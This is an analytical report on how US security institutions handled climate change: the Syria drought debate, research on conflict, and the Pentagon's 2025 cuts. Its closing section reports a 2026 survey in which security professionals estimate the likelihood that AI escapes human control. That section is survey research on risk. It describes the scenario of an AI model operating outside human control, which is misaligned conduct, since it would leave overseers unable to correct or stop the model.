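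Both teams tested many kinds of message, so their results are evidence about backfire in general more than about security frames. The results still make it unlikely that climate messages usually drive skeptics away. Ordinary samples contain too few of the most committed opponents to rule out a small backlash among them.

### Voters, legislators and officials

All of these experiments tested the public. Participants in Motta's experiment spent an average of 73 seconds on the page with their article, had no decision to make about it and never had to defend their answers. Officials who receive a briefing can question the speaker, ask colleagues to check the claims and compare the request with others competing for the same money. They also have to consider how agreeing would affect their own programs. Experiments on security professionals are a better guide to how officials will judge a briefing.

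The public results matter more for political cover, meaning how safe it is for an official or legislator to support something that voters might dislike. The narrow effect that researchers keep finding may be enough for that purpose. When the House voted in 2017 on a provision for a study of vulnerable bases, its defenders needed voters only to accept that climate change was a proper subject for the armed forces, not to support emissions cuts. The general in Bolsen's experiment achieved something close to that acceptance. But few voters will have heard of the provision, and none of the experiments measured whether a security message makes people more forgiving of a politician who votes for such a measure.

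Researchers have also mostly asked about renewable energy, power plants, fuel efficiency and international agreements on emissions, whereas the Pentagon spent most of its effort on keeping bases usable. Motta and colleagues acknowledged that they might have found more support for measures closer to the military's own work, or for adaptation. A security message could plausibly raise support for a floodwall more than for a carbon limit, but these experiments hardly test that.

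If Zhou was right that people with a strong interest in politics resist most, members of Congress and their staff are probably harder to persuade than the average respondent. Serving members of the armed forces may be easier to persuade. In a separate survey of service members in January 2019, Motta and colleagues found that more than three-quarters expected climate change to damage US bases, and nearly two-thirds expected it to cause military conflict over food and water.

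## Was the link between climate and conflict overstated?

Advocates overstated the link for particular wars, most clearly the Syrian civil war. There is better support for the general claim that climate change makes violence somewhat more likely in poor and badly governed countries, though researchers disagree about the size of the effect and think other causes matter more. Claims about flooded runways and soldiers with heatstroke are easier to defend because people can check them against a base's records.

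### How a drought became a slogan

The Syrian uprising began in early 2011, after a severe drought in the country's northeast. A year later Femia and Werrell (2012), the founders of the Center for Climate & Security, connected the two in a short briefing, *Syria*. They began by blaming "a brutal and out-of-touch regime", then added that environmental and economic changes, including drought, had weakened the bond between Syrians and their government. That order of importance soon got lost. In September 2013 the Washington Post headlined an article about their work *Drought Helped Cause Syria's War. Will Climate Change Bring More Like It?* (Plumer, 2013).

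The claim gained a basis in climate science when Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015) published *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*. Their argument had four steps:

1. Drought: rainfall in the region had been declining for decades, as climate models predicted, and this made such a severe three-year drought two to three times as likely.
2. Crop failure: farming in the northeast, which years of bad water management had already weakened, collapsed.
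3. Migration: as many as 1.5 million people left for the edges of the cities, where many Iraqi refugees had already settled.
4. Unrest: overcrowding, unemployment and crime in these neglected districts fed the protests of 2011.

Kelley and colleagues did their own statistical work on the first step and relied on others' reports for the rest. Politicians mostly repeated the conclusion. President Barack Obama said that drought related to climate change had "helped fuel the early unrest in Syria", and Al Gore called climate change "the underlying story" of what had gone wrong there. Senator Bernie Sanders said the study showed that climate change "is directly related to the growth of terrorism", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Study Challenges Warming Link to Syrian Civil War*.

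The scientists defended the politicians in Fortune. *Why Prince Charles is Right to Link the Syrian War to Climate Change* (Mohtadi, Cane and colleagues, 2015) called the prince, Obama and Secretary of State John Kerry "spot on" for seeing the drought as one important factor in the war, while stressing that it was not the sole cause. Yet the scientists also quoted their original paper, in which they had written that it is "impossible to know" whether the drought was a primary or substantial factor. If so, they could not know that it was an important one either.

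### The dispute over each step

Two years later Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, examined the evidence for each step. They agreed that the northeast had suffered a terrible drought. In the rainy season of 2007–08, the driest on record there, the town of Qamishli received a quarter of its usual rain and Deir ez-Zor only 12 percent. But the drought lasted three years, not the five or six that some advocates claimed, and it missed much of the country. Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had more rain than usual in those years. Dara'a, the southern town where mass protests took hold in March 2011, had close to normal rainfall.

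Selby and colleagues also doubted the long-term drying. Kelley's team had used 25 weather stations in Syria and 14 other countries and territories. Only five showed a significant decline in rainfall, even by a lenient statistical standard, and only one of those was in Syria. Kelley's team replied with newer evidence, which Werrell and Femia (2017) quote in *The climate factor in Syrian instability*. Other researchers had concluded from tree rings that 1998 to 2012 was the driest 15-year period in 900 years in the Levant, the lands along the eastern Mediterranean. This is a strong reason to think the region's climate was changing, but it does not show that the drought reached Dara'a.

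The farmers also had troubles other than drought. In May 2008 the government abolished fuel subsidies, and the price of fuel rose by 342 percent overnight. It abolished fertilizer subsidies a year later. The US embassy blamed the poor 2008 wheat harvest in Hasakah, the worst-hit province, mostly on a late frost. Farmers there irrigated most of their wheat, so Selby and colleagues thought that losing cheap fuel and fertilizer must have hurt them more than losing rain. Peter Gleick, whose work they had also criticized, objected that they had defined drought by rainfall alone and ignored groundwater and soil moisture. His point matters for irrigated farms because their wells can run dry.

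Later satellite evidence counts against a lasting collapse of Syrian farming. In *Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus* (2022), Eklund, Theisen and colleagues found that cropland recovered quickly after 2009 and saw no sign that farmers had abandoned land on a large scale. This suggests that many of those who left came back, according to *The role of drought in Syrian war was exaggerated* (2022), a news summary of the research.

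The figure of 1.5 million migrants came from a short news report that cited a single Syrian official. Selby and colleagues suspect he meant the number of people affected by the drought, which the United Nations estimated at 1.3 million. The most common estimate was that 40,000 to 60,000 families moved. By a rough calculation, these families accounted for 4 to 12 percent of the growth of Syria's cities between 2003 and 2010, whereas Kelley's team had implied about half.

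Kelley's team answered by citing a 2010 UN figure of 300,000 families and pointed out that nobody had counted the people who left just before the uprising. The UN figure may be a count of people mislabeled as families, because an earlier estimate for Hasakah was 36,000 families, or 200,000 to 300,000 people. The war has made a proper count impossible.

The last step, from migration to unrest, has the least evidence. Kelley's team quoted one displaced farmer. Christiane Fröhlich, one of Selby's coauthors, conducted 32 interviews in Jordan with Syrian refugees who had worked in farming. She heard in only one interview that migrants from the northeast had been involved in the early unrest. A refugee from the Dara'a area said of the migrants, "They went to work and back home." In March 2011 local leaders in Dara'a gave the president's envoy 13 demands, including removing the governor and lowering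 the price of fuel, but none were about drought or migrants. Gleick replied that Fröhlich had conducted too few interviews and questioned how she had chosen the interviewees.

*Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset* (Ash and Obradovich, 2019) provides some indirect support for this step. It uses the brightness of night lights as a stand-in for population. Districts under climatic stress grew darker during the drought, and Sunni Arab areas that had grown brighter between 2005 and 2010 were more likely to have protests. However, the satellite data don't show whether new residents came from Hasakah, Iraq or a nearby village.

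*The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023) summarizes 25 articles on the dispute. In one of them, a 2018 review, Tobias Ide judged it plausible but unproven that climate change had worsened the drought. He found that most scholars accepted that the drought had destroyed livelihoods and that this had driven people to the cities, although some disputed both points. The slogan also depends on the migrants having helped to start the protests, but little was known about whether they had.

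### What it means to say that climate "contributed"

Werrell and Femia replied that Selby and colleagues had attacked a claim nobody serious had made. Advocates had said that climate change contributed to instability and made conflict more likely, but never that it was the sole or even the primary cause. The retired officers' phrase "threat multiplier" likewise implied only a contributing role.

This is a fair description of what most researchers and officers wrote, though not of what Gore said. But Selby and colleagues pointed out that people had described the drought as the spark of the war, its main cause, a significant cause, or a cause of unknown importance. Evidence can count against the first three descriptions. The last is safe from criticism because no one could prove that the drought had no effect at all, but it gives a planner almost nothing to use. An advocate can make one of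 the stronger claims in a speech and retreat to the weakest when a researcher objects.

Cullen Hendrix, a political scientist who works with the Center for Climate & Security, took a position between the two sides. Hendrix (2017), in *A comment on "Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited"*, was convinced that climate affects conflict, but he thought the good evidence came from statistics on hundreds or thousands of cases. Such statistics can show that drought raises the probability of violence, but not that a particular war would not have happened without one, just as accident statistics can't show why a particular car crashed on a wet road. The Syrian drought also hit Jordan, Lebanon and Cyprus, none of which had a civil war.

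Darfur should have served as a warning against overstating the link between climate and conflict. In 2007 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said that the war there began as an ecological crisis caused partly by climate change. Researchers later found that the war neither coincided with nor directly followed a drought, and that Ban's account misrepresented its political causes.

### What researchers find across many conflicts

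The best-known general estimate comes from Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel, who in 2013 combined the results of 60 studies. They found that conflict between groups rose by 14 percent for each standard deviation of change toward hotter weather or more extreme rainfall. A standard deviation measures how much the weather in a place normally varies. *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi 2025) reports the figure as 14 percent per degree Celsius, which is a different quantity.

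Halvard Buhaug and a large group of other researchers challenged the estimate in 2014. They objected to how Hsiang's team had selected studies and to combining results about very different kinds of violence. When they repeated the analysis with some of these problems corrected, the results were mixed and inconclusive.

Researchers also tended to pick countries that were convenient to study or already violent, instead of those most exposed to climate change, as Courtland Adams and colleagues found when they reviewed the literature in 2018. Someone who looks only at wars can usually find an earlier drought, and will miss the droughts that people got through peacefully. Hendrix had noticed a similar problem when he searched one leading journal. Tanzania, with 61 battle deaths between 1989 and 2015, received almost as much attention as Somalia, where the toll was nearly 700 times higher.

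In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned 11 experts, including Buhaug and Burke, to find out what the field agreed on. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced 3 to 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They considered low socioeconomic development, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence much more influential. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they come from people who had disagreed with each other in print.

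In one of the newest surveys of the field, the Zurich political scientist Koubi finds no robust evidence that climate change directly causes groups to fight over scarce resources. In dry parts of Africa, cattle raids can become more common when rain is plentiful, because the animals are healthier and thick vegetation hides the raiders. The evidence for indirect effects is better. For example, a bad harvest lowers incomes, which leaves young men with less to lose by joining a rebellion and the government with less tax revenue to stop them.

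The effects also depend heavily on local conditions. In one study that Koubi cites, a 1°C rise in temperature increased the likelihood of conflict by 54 percent in areas that farmers shared with herders, and by 17 percent elsewhere. This comes closer to what the retired officers meant by a threat multiplier than anything in the Syrian record. It is also useful, because a government can negotiate grazing rights before the next drought. But *Bridging Research and Policy on Climate Change and Conflict* summarizes a 2018 survey of the field by Joshua Busby, who thought the evidence was still too limited to guide specific policies.

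### Objections to the security frame itself

Some critics would object to the security frame even if the evidence linking climate change to war were much stronger. The political scientist Daniel Deudney made the classic case in 1990, before any US national security strategy had mentioned climate change. He argued that security institutions exist to deal with organized violence between states, and that environmental damage has little in common with such violence in its causes or remedies. He doubted that environmental damage would lead to wars between states. He also feared that campaigners who borrowed the emotional force of nationalism would undermine the international cooperation that environmental problems require.

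Some later writing supports his view. In Defense One's *Climate Security is National Security* (2023), the defense analyst Andrew Hoehn and the journalist Thom Shanker call climate change "a new enemy" and suggest that the United States and Australia could use China's poor record on emissions to compete with it for influence in the Pacific. The Breakthrough Institute essay argues instead that planners who really believed climate change threatened the nation's existence would work with China to cut emissions, starting with their own. But when President Joe Biden ordered the federal government to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, he exempted activities related to combat, intelligence and military training.

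Deudney's objection is weaker when it comes to adaptation, because protecting a naval base from floods is already the navy's job.

Other critics worry that the frame presents migrants as a danger. In 2015 the president of the European Commission, Jean-Claude Juncker, called climate change one of the root causes of the new migration to Europe, and commentators began to describe Syrians as climate refugees. The World Bank's projection of up to 216 million climate migrants by 2050 counts people who would move within their own countries, though it can be mistaken for a forecast of migration across borders. Ahuja, in *Weather as War*, criticizes the climate-refugee account of Syria for its environmental determinism and its treatment of race. In another article he argues that this account reduces Syrians to people driven by the weather and leaves out the political demands they risked their lives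 for.

The climate explanation could also help the government that Syrians were protesting against. Erika Weinthal and colleagues found that Syrian officials played down the drought and, when others drew attention to it, blamed it on global climate change. Francesca de Châtel, who did fieldwork in Syria in 2008 and 2009, thought the government's response mattered more than the drought itself, and that talk of climate change distracted from decades of water mismanagement. Werrell and Femia shared this concern and said the Assad regime should not be treated as blameless. But they added that underestimating the risk can also lead to bad policy, and that governments should not wait for conclusive proof before preparing. That is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't justify confidence about what caused a particular war.

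### What the overstatement cost

Hendrix predicted in 2017 that correcting the Syrian story would do some harm. He feared that many people would take the correction to mean "all this talk of climate change and conflict is wrong", when the evidence showed only that the effect on one war was unclear. Selby and colleagues blamed the exaggeration instead, writing in a rejoinder quoted by Geographical Imaginations' *Climate change and the war in the Syria* that careless claims risked "climate conflict talk fuelling climate scepticism". They had no doubt that climate change would affect conflict.

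Opponents did use the correction. The Competitive Enterprise Institute publicized it and cited it alongside Sanders's remark about terrorism. The record of an April 2019 House hearing includes a copy of the paper. For once, critics of the security case could cite researchers who fully accepted climate science.

There is little sign that this changed any defense decision. Scott Perry argued against the 2017 study of vulnerable bases by citing military priorities and paperwork, and the study did not depend on any theory about Syria. The partisan House vote of 2014 came before Kelley's paper, so disappointment with that research cannot explain the vote.

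The slogan has also persisted despite the criticism. In 2023 Hoehn and Shanker still wrote that drought had "played a key role" in the migration that put pressure on the Assad government. *Growing risk of child labor in the Middle East and North Africa*, a recent journal article, partly attributes the war to a "five-year drought" that began in 2007, although the rains had largely returned by 2010. The error seems to have done little harm to advocates and probably did more to readers, who learned a simple and doubtful explanation of a war that has killed hundreds of thousands of people.

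### Distant wars and flooded runways

Hoehn and Shanker also make a very different kind of claim in their essay, one that a skeptical member of Congress could check by asking for the records. Floodwater has closed runways at bases in the American heartland, and aircraft have difficulty taking off in hot, humid air. General Daniel Hokanson, the head of the National Guard Bureau, said that his troops help with fire seasons that now "kind of run year-round".

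| Claim | How to check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Drought helped cause Syria's war | Trace each step from rainfall to protest | Who moved, why, and whether they protested |
| Climate change raises the risk of civil war | Compare many countries over many years | The size of the effect, and where it applies |
| Floods close runways | Read the base's logs and repair bills | How much of the flooding is due to climate change |
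| Heat injures troops in training | Count cases at military clinics | Whether hotter weather, harder training or better diagnosis explains a rise |
| Helicopters carry less in hot air | Test the aircraft | How many such days to expect |
| The Guard is fighting more fires | Count missions and days on duty | Whether there are more fires or governors ask for help more readily |

The practical claims are also uncertain, and several of the uncertainties concern how much to blame on climate change, but the answer often makes little difference to a base commander. Langley Air Force Base, where the land is also sinking, needs protection from rising water however much of the rise is due to climate change. The Syrian war, however, is a reason to worry about the next drought only if drought helped bring it about.

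Mistakes about bases are also easier to correct. If an engineer overestimates flooding and builds a wall too high, tide gauges will show the error after some years. Scholars have argued about Syria since 2012 and may never agree, because the best evidence would have been interviews and migration counts from 2010.

A planner who considered only claims that are easy to check would still miss serious dangers. A war between two states over a river, for example, could do far more harm than every flooded runway in the United States. Armed forces have to think about such dangers before anyone can prove them, and scenarios let them do so. In June 2022 the US Navy and Marine Corps held a war game set in October 2030, in which a typhoon changes course and strikes ships carrying 1,200 Marines to the western Pacific. The players could learn whether the ships had a safe port without first agreeing on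 whether climate change had caused the storm.

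## Why did the Pentagon drop climate change in 2025, and what survived?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dropped climate change because he considered it a left-wing cause with no place in a department that exists to fight wars. Within two months of taking office in January 2025, he had canceled research, ordered mentions of climate change removed from mission statements, and forbidden planners to budget for climate initiatives. He explicitly allowed work on bad weather and the protection of bases, and some of that work continues under other names. Less of the planning for how the climate will differ in 50 years has survived.

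### What the administration removed

In February 2025, Hegseth wanted to cut the military budget by 8 percent in each of the next five years. Price (2025) reported for public radio, in *Cutting climate initiatives at the DOD could come at a cost*, that when reporters asked about the cuts, Hegseth mentioned climate programs first. He said the department was not in the business of "solving the global thermostat". According to Britzky of CNN, Hegseth's acting deputy, Robert Salesses, promised to end spending on "so-called 'climate change' and other woke programs", which he said had set the military back under the previous administration.

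On 7 March 2025, the Pentagon canceled 91 studies and said this would save more than $30 million in the first year, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Culls Social Science Research* (2025). It was closing its whole social science portfolio, not only climate research. The press release, reprinted in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025), names ten of the canceled studies. Only two have "climate" in their titles, and others dealt with extremism, conspiracy theories and how officers from different cultures think about time.

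The climate studies that the Pentagon stopped funding mostly examined whether a hotter planet would make poor countries less stable, which is one of the most disputed parts of the security case. A Department of Defense list of terminated grants includes a $3.1 million grant to the University of Michigan for work on population, climate and stability in sub-Saharan Africa. Another grant of about the same size went to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for a study of climate, food and cities as precursors of instability in Africa.

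Two days later, Hegseth wrote on X that the department "does not do climate change crap". *Pentagon starts purging 'climate change crap'* (Waldman, 2025) reports, citing two former officials, that staff had already spent weeks searching outside contracts for the word "climate" so they could cancel the work. On 11 March the Pentagon's press secretary, Sean Parnell, ordered employees to stop promoting climate change and diversity programs and to take down related signs, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

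The most important order came on 17 March, in a two-page memo from Hegseth to the department's leaders. He called climate considerations "unrelated to the Department's mission" (Department of Defense, 2025). He told every part of the department to remove climate change from its mission statement, and he told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to revise existing policies to match. He also barred anyone from planning or budgeting for "climate change initiatives" in the five-year defense program, and he told the head of the cost assessment office and the comptroller to enforce the ban. Any new concern needs both offices' approval to get money, so Hegseth was closing the normal route from strategy to budget.

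The armed services followed. Navy Secretary John Phelan rescinded the Navy's Climate Action 2030 program on 22 April, and Parnell summed up the policy as "less woke, more warfighting", according to the Department of Defense's *This Week in DOD* (2025). The Army, Navy, Air Force and Coast Guard climate plans disappeared from public websites, and the Pentagon closed an online portal of climate data. In September, Hegseth told hundreds of senior officers at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia, that there would be "no more climate change worship".

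The amount of money involved is harder to establish. Floodlight's *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops* reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting $1.6 billion in "wasteful" climate spending, and that the Biden administration had requested $5 billion for climate initiatives in fiscal 2024. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, found that the cuts included a $6 million grant for reducing emissions from Navy ships but could not determine where most of the rest would fall. Scientific American put the 2024 request for adaptation alone at $3.7 billion. If a comparable amount was still in the budget, the proposed cut would have left much of it in place.

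### The threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, US intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual assessment of worldwide threats. It had appeared in the assessments since at least 2009, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list*. Senator Angus King of Maine pointed out that all 11 previous reports had included it and asked Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, whether the problem had been solved. She replied that the agencies had concentrated on the "most extreme and critical direct threats" and that awareness of the environment they worked in was "a given". She said she had not told anyone to leave climate change out.

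The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) still mentioned an effect of climate change, stating that "melting sea ice" was opening the Arctic to shipping and energy companies. In the next assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote only that Arctic shipping lanes were becoming "more accessible" and gave no cause. Its closest reference to climate change was a sentence about extreme weather driving migration, particularly from Central America.

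Both assessments state that they deal mainly with the coming year, which would be a good reason to leave out slow changes. But the agencies did not apply this limit consistently. In 2026 they forecast how many missiles could reach the United States in 2035, and discussed the danger from a code-breaking quantum computer that no country has built.

Gabbard also cut back the office that covered climate and the environment on the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' long-range judgments. She accused the office of pursuing a "political agenda" that ran counter to the president's priorities, according to Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*. This differs from the reason she gave King. Sikorsky, a former intelligence officer who directs the Center for Climate & Security, had predicted in 2025 that the omission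 would discourage analysts from warning about climate risks. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether analysts are withholding warnings.

### The administration's reasons

Hegseth mainly argued in the March memo that the department should focus on the readiness of its forces, unclouded by "unrelated political ideologies and agendas". According to the press release on the canceled studies, research must likewise help to "develop and field advanced military capabilities". Scott Perry had made a similar argument in the House in 2017, objecting that climate reports took officers' time away from the enemy. Someone who fully accepts climate science could still prefer to spend a limited budget on missiles.

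The financial argument is weaker. Tom Ellison, deputy director of the Center for Climate & Security, told Floodlight that the Pentagon spends $30 million about every 20 minutes. He had a stake, since his group and Virginia Tech had lost a $2 million grant, but his arithmetic is right for a budget of $850 billion a year. Later in March, Hegseth announced $800 million in cuts to wasteful spending. At most about $100 million of that was for climate work, according to an estimate in *Hegseth* (Waldman 2025).

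In the memo, Hegseth objected to treating climate change as part of the department's mission. He did not dispute there that seas are rising or that storms damage bases.

### What survived

In the memo's last point on climate, Hegseth wrote that nothing in the memo prevented the department from assessing how weather affects operations, reducing weather-related risks, carrying out environmental assessments or "improving the resilience of military installations". These exceptions cover most of the work the Pentagon had done on bases since 2016, including repairs such as those at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, where the Air Force spent nearly $5 billion after Hurricane Michael, partly to help the base withstand future storms.

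Hegseth also couldn't repeal laws by memo, and the 2018 defense act requires the services to consider energy and climate resilience in the master plans of their major installations. In the same memo, he told his staff to draft proposals asking Congress to lift legal requirements for training that did not help with fighting, but he asked for nothing similar on climate. The directive that assigns responsibility for climate adaptation also survived, though its title no longer mentions climate.

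Some of the most practical work never had to be justified as a response to climate change. The Army opened a center at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 2019 to teach how to prevent and treat heat illness. Its staff have soldiers cool their arms in cold water during breaks and wrap overheated troops in frozen bed sheets. The rate of heat exhaustion in the armed forces rose 52 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to Floodlight, so commanders have reason to keep the center whatever they think about climate change.

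By late 2026, officials were justifying similar work by citing dangers other than climate change. *90 Days No Help* (Trevithick, 2026) describes Fortress America, an effort to enable bases to run for 90 days without outside help, using new nuclear reactors and modernized infrastructure. The main worry is that enemies could use cyberattacks to cripple units before they leave their bases. *New guide lays out how Army installations can coordinate with local agencies* (Myers, 2026), published in November, describes a handbook on preparing for disasters with local authorities, which came out after an Army meeting on critical infrastructure.

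Former officials who support climate planning have also changed their language. John Conger, a senior Pentagon official under President Barack Obama, defended the programs in March 2025 by saying they were about "missions and not emissions". In July 2026 he urged the Pentagon to prepare for El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean that changes weather around the world. He argued in *El Nino is a threat indicator* (Conger, 2026) that forces must cope with actual conditions "whatever one's views on long-term climate trends".

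These efforts overlap with climate adaptation but do not replace it. A base with its own reactor can keep running through a power cut, whether a hacker or a hurricane causes it, but the reactor doesn't help if the base's pier is too low. An El Niño forecast gives commanders a few months' notice, but Will Rogers, a former climate adviser to the secretary of the Army, told Waldman that the military designs its buildings to last 50 years, and that the climate will be different by then. An engineer who plans only for today's weather may build a hangar that floods halfway through its life. Rogers also feared that the memo would discourage career staff from doing work it technically allowed. The Pentagon also closed the data portal, which made that work harder even for willing staff.

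### How the first Trump administration differed

Trump was hostile to climate policy in his first term too, but the Pentagon kept planning for climate change. Jim Mattis, his first defense secretary, called climate change a challenge requiring a "whole-of-government response". Dan Coats, his director of national intelligence, kept it in the annual threat assessments. In 2019 the intelligence agencies warned that climate change was likely to fuel "economic distress, and social discontent". That year, the White House tried and failed to set up a climate review panel under William Happer, a National Security Council official and prominent opponent of mainstream climate science.

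The 2025 purge's cut to social science research had a precedent. Defense Secretary Mark Esper reviewed department-wide spending and found over $5 billion to cut from the fiscal 2021 budget. COSSA's *Administration Plans to Eliminate DOD Social Science Research Program* lists the Pentagon's social science program among the planned cuts. A spokesman told Inside Higher Ed that the issue was whether a dollar spent on the research did more for military capability than a dollar spent elsewhere, not whether the research was good. COSSA, which represents social science organizations, warned that the program was easy to end because Congress gave it no direct appropriation.

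The program survived that attempt and awarded new grants in 2022 and 2023. Hegseth's department ended it in 2025. One of the program's researchers argued in Breaking Defense (2025) that this might violate the congressional authorization for the projects, but the department went ahead.

The most obvious difference between Trump's two terms is who was in charge. Mattis and Coats considered climate change part of their work, and a White House that ignores a subject can leave such officials free to work on it. Hegseth had long rejected climate science, and he issued orders accordingly. But the Biden administration had also made the programs larger and more ambitious by then, so comparing the two terms can't show how much Hegseth himself mattered.

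### What the allies did

Other governments continued this work. NATO's center on climate change and security, in Montreal, started a regular bulletin, *The CCASCOE Brief*, in May 2026 and published the third issue in September (NATO Climate Change & Security Centre of Excellence, 2026). The featured contributor was Caroline Baxter, a former Pentagon official who had helped build the data portal that the Pentagon closed. The bulletin carries a notice that its articles do not necessarily represent NATO policy, so it is evidence that the center is active, but not that the alliance agrees with what it publishes.

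Intelligence assessments are better evidence. According to Sikorsky, Germany has published one on climate risk, and Britain released a report on nature, biodiversity and security in early 2026. Australia has completed a similar study but had not published it by March 2026. Sikorsky presents these as a partial substitute for the American analysis allies used to rely on, and she wants more countries to write them. But a published assessment does not show that a defense ministry has changed its plans or spent any money. Most of the evidence for planning and spending in allied forces predates 2025.

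### Which explanation fits best?

Party identity explains a lot of the Pentagon's decision to drop climate change. Officials searched for a word instead of reviewing what each contract was for, and they repeatedly grouped climate change with diversity programs. In another March memo, Hegseth canceled grants for research on climate change, social science, diversity and the response to COVID-19 (Coote, 2025, *Defense Dept. cuts $580M in funding deemed wasteful*). These subjects have little in common except that many conservatives associate them with their political opponents.

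The objections were partisan too. *Warren, Lawmakers to Hegseth* (2025), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, names four members of the Senate Armed Services Committee who wrote to defend the programs, all Democrats. In 2017, by contrast, 46 House Republicans voted to keep a study of vulnerable bases. Warren may not have asked any Republicans to sign, so the contrast is only limited evidence that Republican support fell. Partisanship also doesn't fully explain why the Pentagon dropped climate change, since the parties were already divided over the issue in Trump's first term, when the planning continued.

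The programs' association with President Joe Biden helps explain the change. The Department of Defense's *Climate Adaptation Plan 2024–2027* (2024), published two months before the election, combined protecting bases with goals such as net-zero installations and fleets. The Pentagon submitted it to the National Climate Task Force, a White House body. A new administration looking for its predecessor's climate policy would have found much of the military's work on floods and heat in the same document.

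Bret Strogen, an Army energy adviser in Trump's first term, thought that the Biden administration might have made programs targets by including climate in so many of them. He told Waldman that the Pentagon needs to prepare for floods and drought but that reducing emissions is not its role. Hegseth's memo similarly allowed work on resilience and weather but banned climate initiatives. But Hegseth and Gabbard also removed things that Biden had not introduced, including the social science program and the threat assessments' passages on climate.

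There is no sign that milder language about climate change would have saved the Pentagon's programs. Obama's Pentagon mostly used the modest phrase "threat multiplier", and Trump's 2017 strategy still left climate change out. Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary, went further in 2021 and called climate change an "existential threat to our nation's security". Hegseth's jibe about "worship" and a Pentagon spokesman's complaint about "climate zealotry" suggest that the tone of such statements annoyed them.

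Weak support inside the services probably made the purge easier. A memo was enough to end the Navy's climate program, and the services' plans disappeared quietly. Most of the people who defended the work in public were former civilian officials, several of them Democratic appointees. Serving officers can't easily criticize the secretary, though, so their silence may not mean indifference. In Axios' *From subs to bases, "climate change crap" has consequences for U.S. military*, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said he took Hegseth's slogans with a grain of salt because "the operating military knows how critical these things are".

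The administration prefers to explain the decision as a return to preparing for war, but two facts count against this. Germany and Britain still produced their assessments, even though European governments are closer to Russia than the US is and, according to US intelligence agencies, most regard it as their greatest adversary. In 2026, after dropping climate change, the US agencies also listed organized crime, illegal drugs and migration among their top concerns. The administration was willing to treat diffuse, nonmilitary problems as security threats when they fit the president's priorities.

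Party identity seems to best explain why the administration acted, and the tie to Biden's program why it went so much further than in Trump's first term. Weak ownership of the issue may explain why it met so little resistance. These causes cannot be cleanly separated from a single case, especially since the Biden administration's enthusiasm probably deepened the partisan divide.

### Which steps of uptake lasted

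| Step of uptake | Position before 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Climate change in threat assessments since at least 2009 | Gone from two assessments in a row |
| Formal assessment | Funded research, a climate office on the intelligence council, a data portal | Research canceled, office cut back, portal closed |
| Legal or policy mandate | 2018 law on base master plans, Directive 4715.21 | No repeal by memo, directive renamed but still assigning duties |
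| Routine planning | Work on floods, heat and power supply, guided by climate projections | Allowed as weather and resilience work, with less access to projections |
| Budget | $5 billion requested for fiscal 2024 | Climate initiatives banned, $1.6 billion cut proposed, base resilience exempt |

Mentions of climate change were the easiest to remove, because an official only had to leave them out of the next document. Formal assessments did not last much longer, because they need money and willing analysts every year, and the social science program had no appropriation of its own to protect it.

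Legal mandates held up best, though one-time requirements are weaker than standing ones. Congress ordered the 2019 report on vulnerable bases only once, so the Pentagon's duty ended on delivery. The rule on master plans applies whenever a base updates its plan. Even a standing rule does not guarantee good work, as the Pentagon's thin response to the 2008 law showed.

Routine planning survived where it solved a problem commanders already had, such as heatstroke or power cuts. Spending is the hardest to judge. Hegseth's ban applies to "climate change initiatives", which are easy to find when they have a name and a budget line. Raising the floor of a new hangar has no name or budget line of its own, so the published budget does not show whether designers are still doing it.

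## What do security institutions already believe about AI loss of control?

In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology asked 111 American national security professionals how likely AI is to escape human control within ten years, and the median answer was 33 percent. The institutions where most of them have worked have committed themselves to much less. US intelligence agencies gave the subject two sentences in their 2026 threat assessment. Congress has told the Pentagon to prepare for very advanced AI, but the law never uses the words "loss of control".

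### The survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of current and former officials, military officers and outside experts. The researchers sent 350 invitations through their institute's professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and collected answers from April 30 to July 15. Of the 111 people who finished the survey, 87 percent worked for the US government or had done so, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior directors from the National Security Council. The Future of Life Institute funded the work. The nonprofit wants a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

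| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers 15% to 75%; 87% said at least 10% |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% said at least 10%; most gave lower figures, typically 1% to under 5% |
| Probability of human extinction from AI within 50 years | Majority said under 1% |
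| Highest acceptable probability of such a catastrophe, in return for the benefits of leading in AI | 35% said under 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
| Year when AI matches humans in all domains | Median 2032 |
| Would reliable warning signs come first? | 39% confident, 39% skeptical, 5% very confident |

People disagreed about control more than the median suggests. Their answers clustered toward the high and low ends, so relatively few thought the chance was about one in three.

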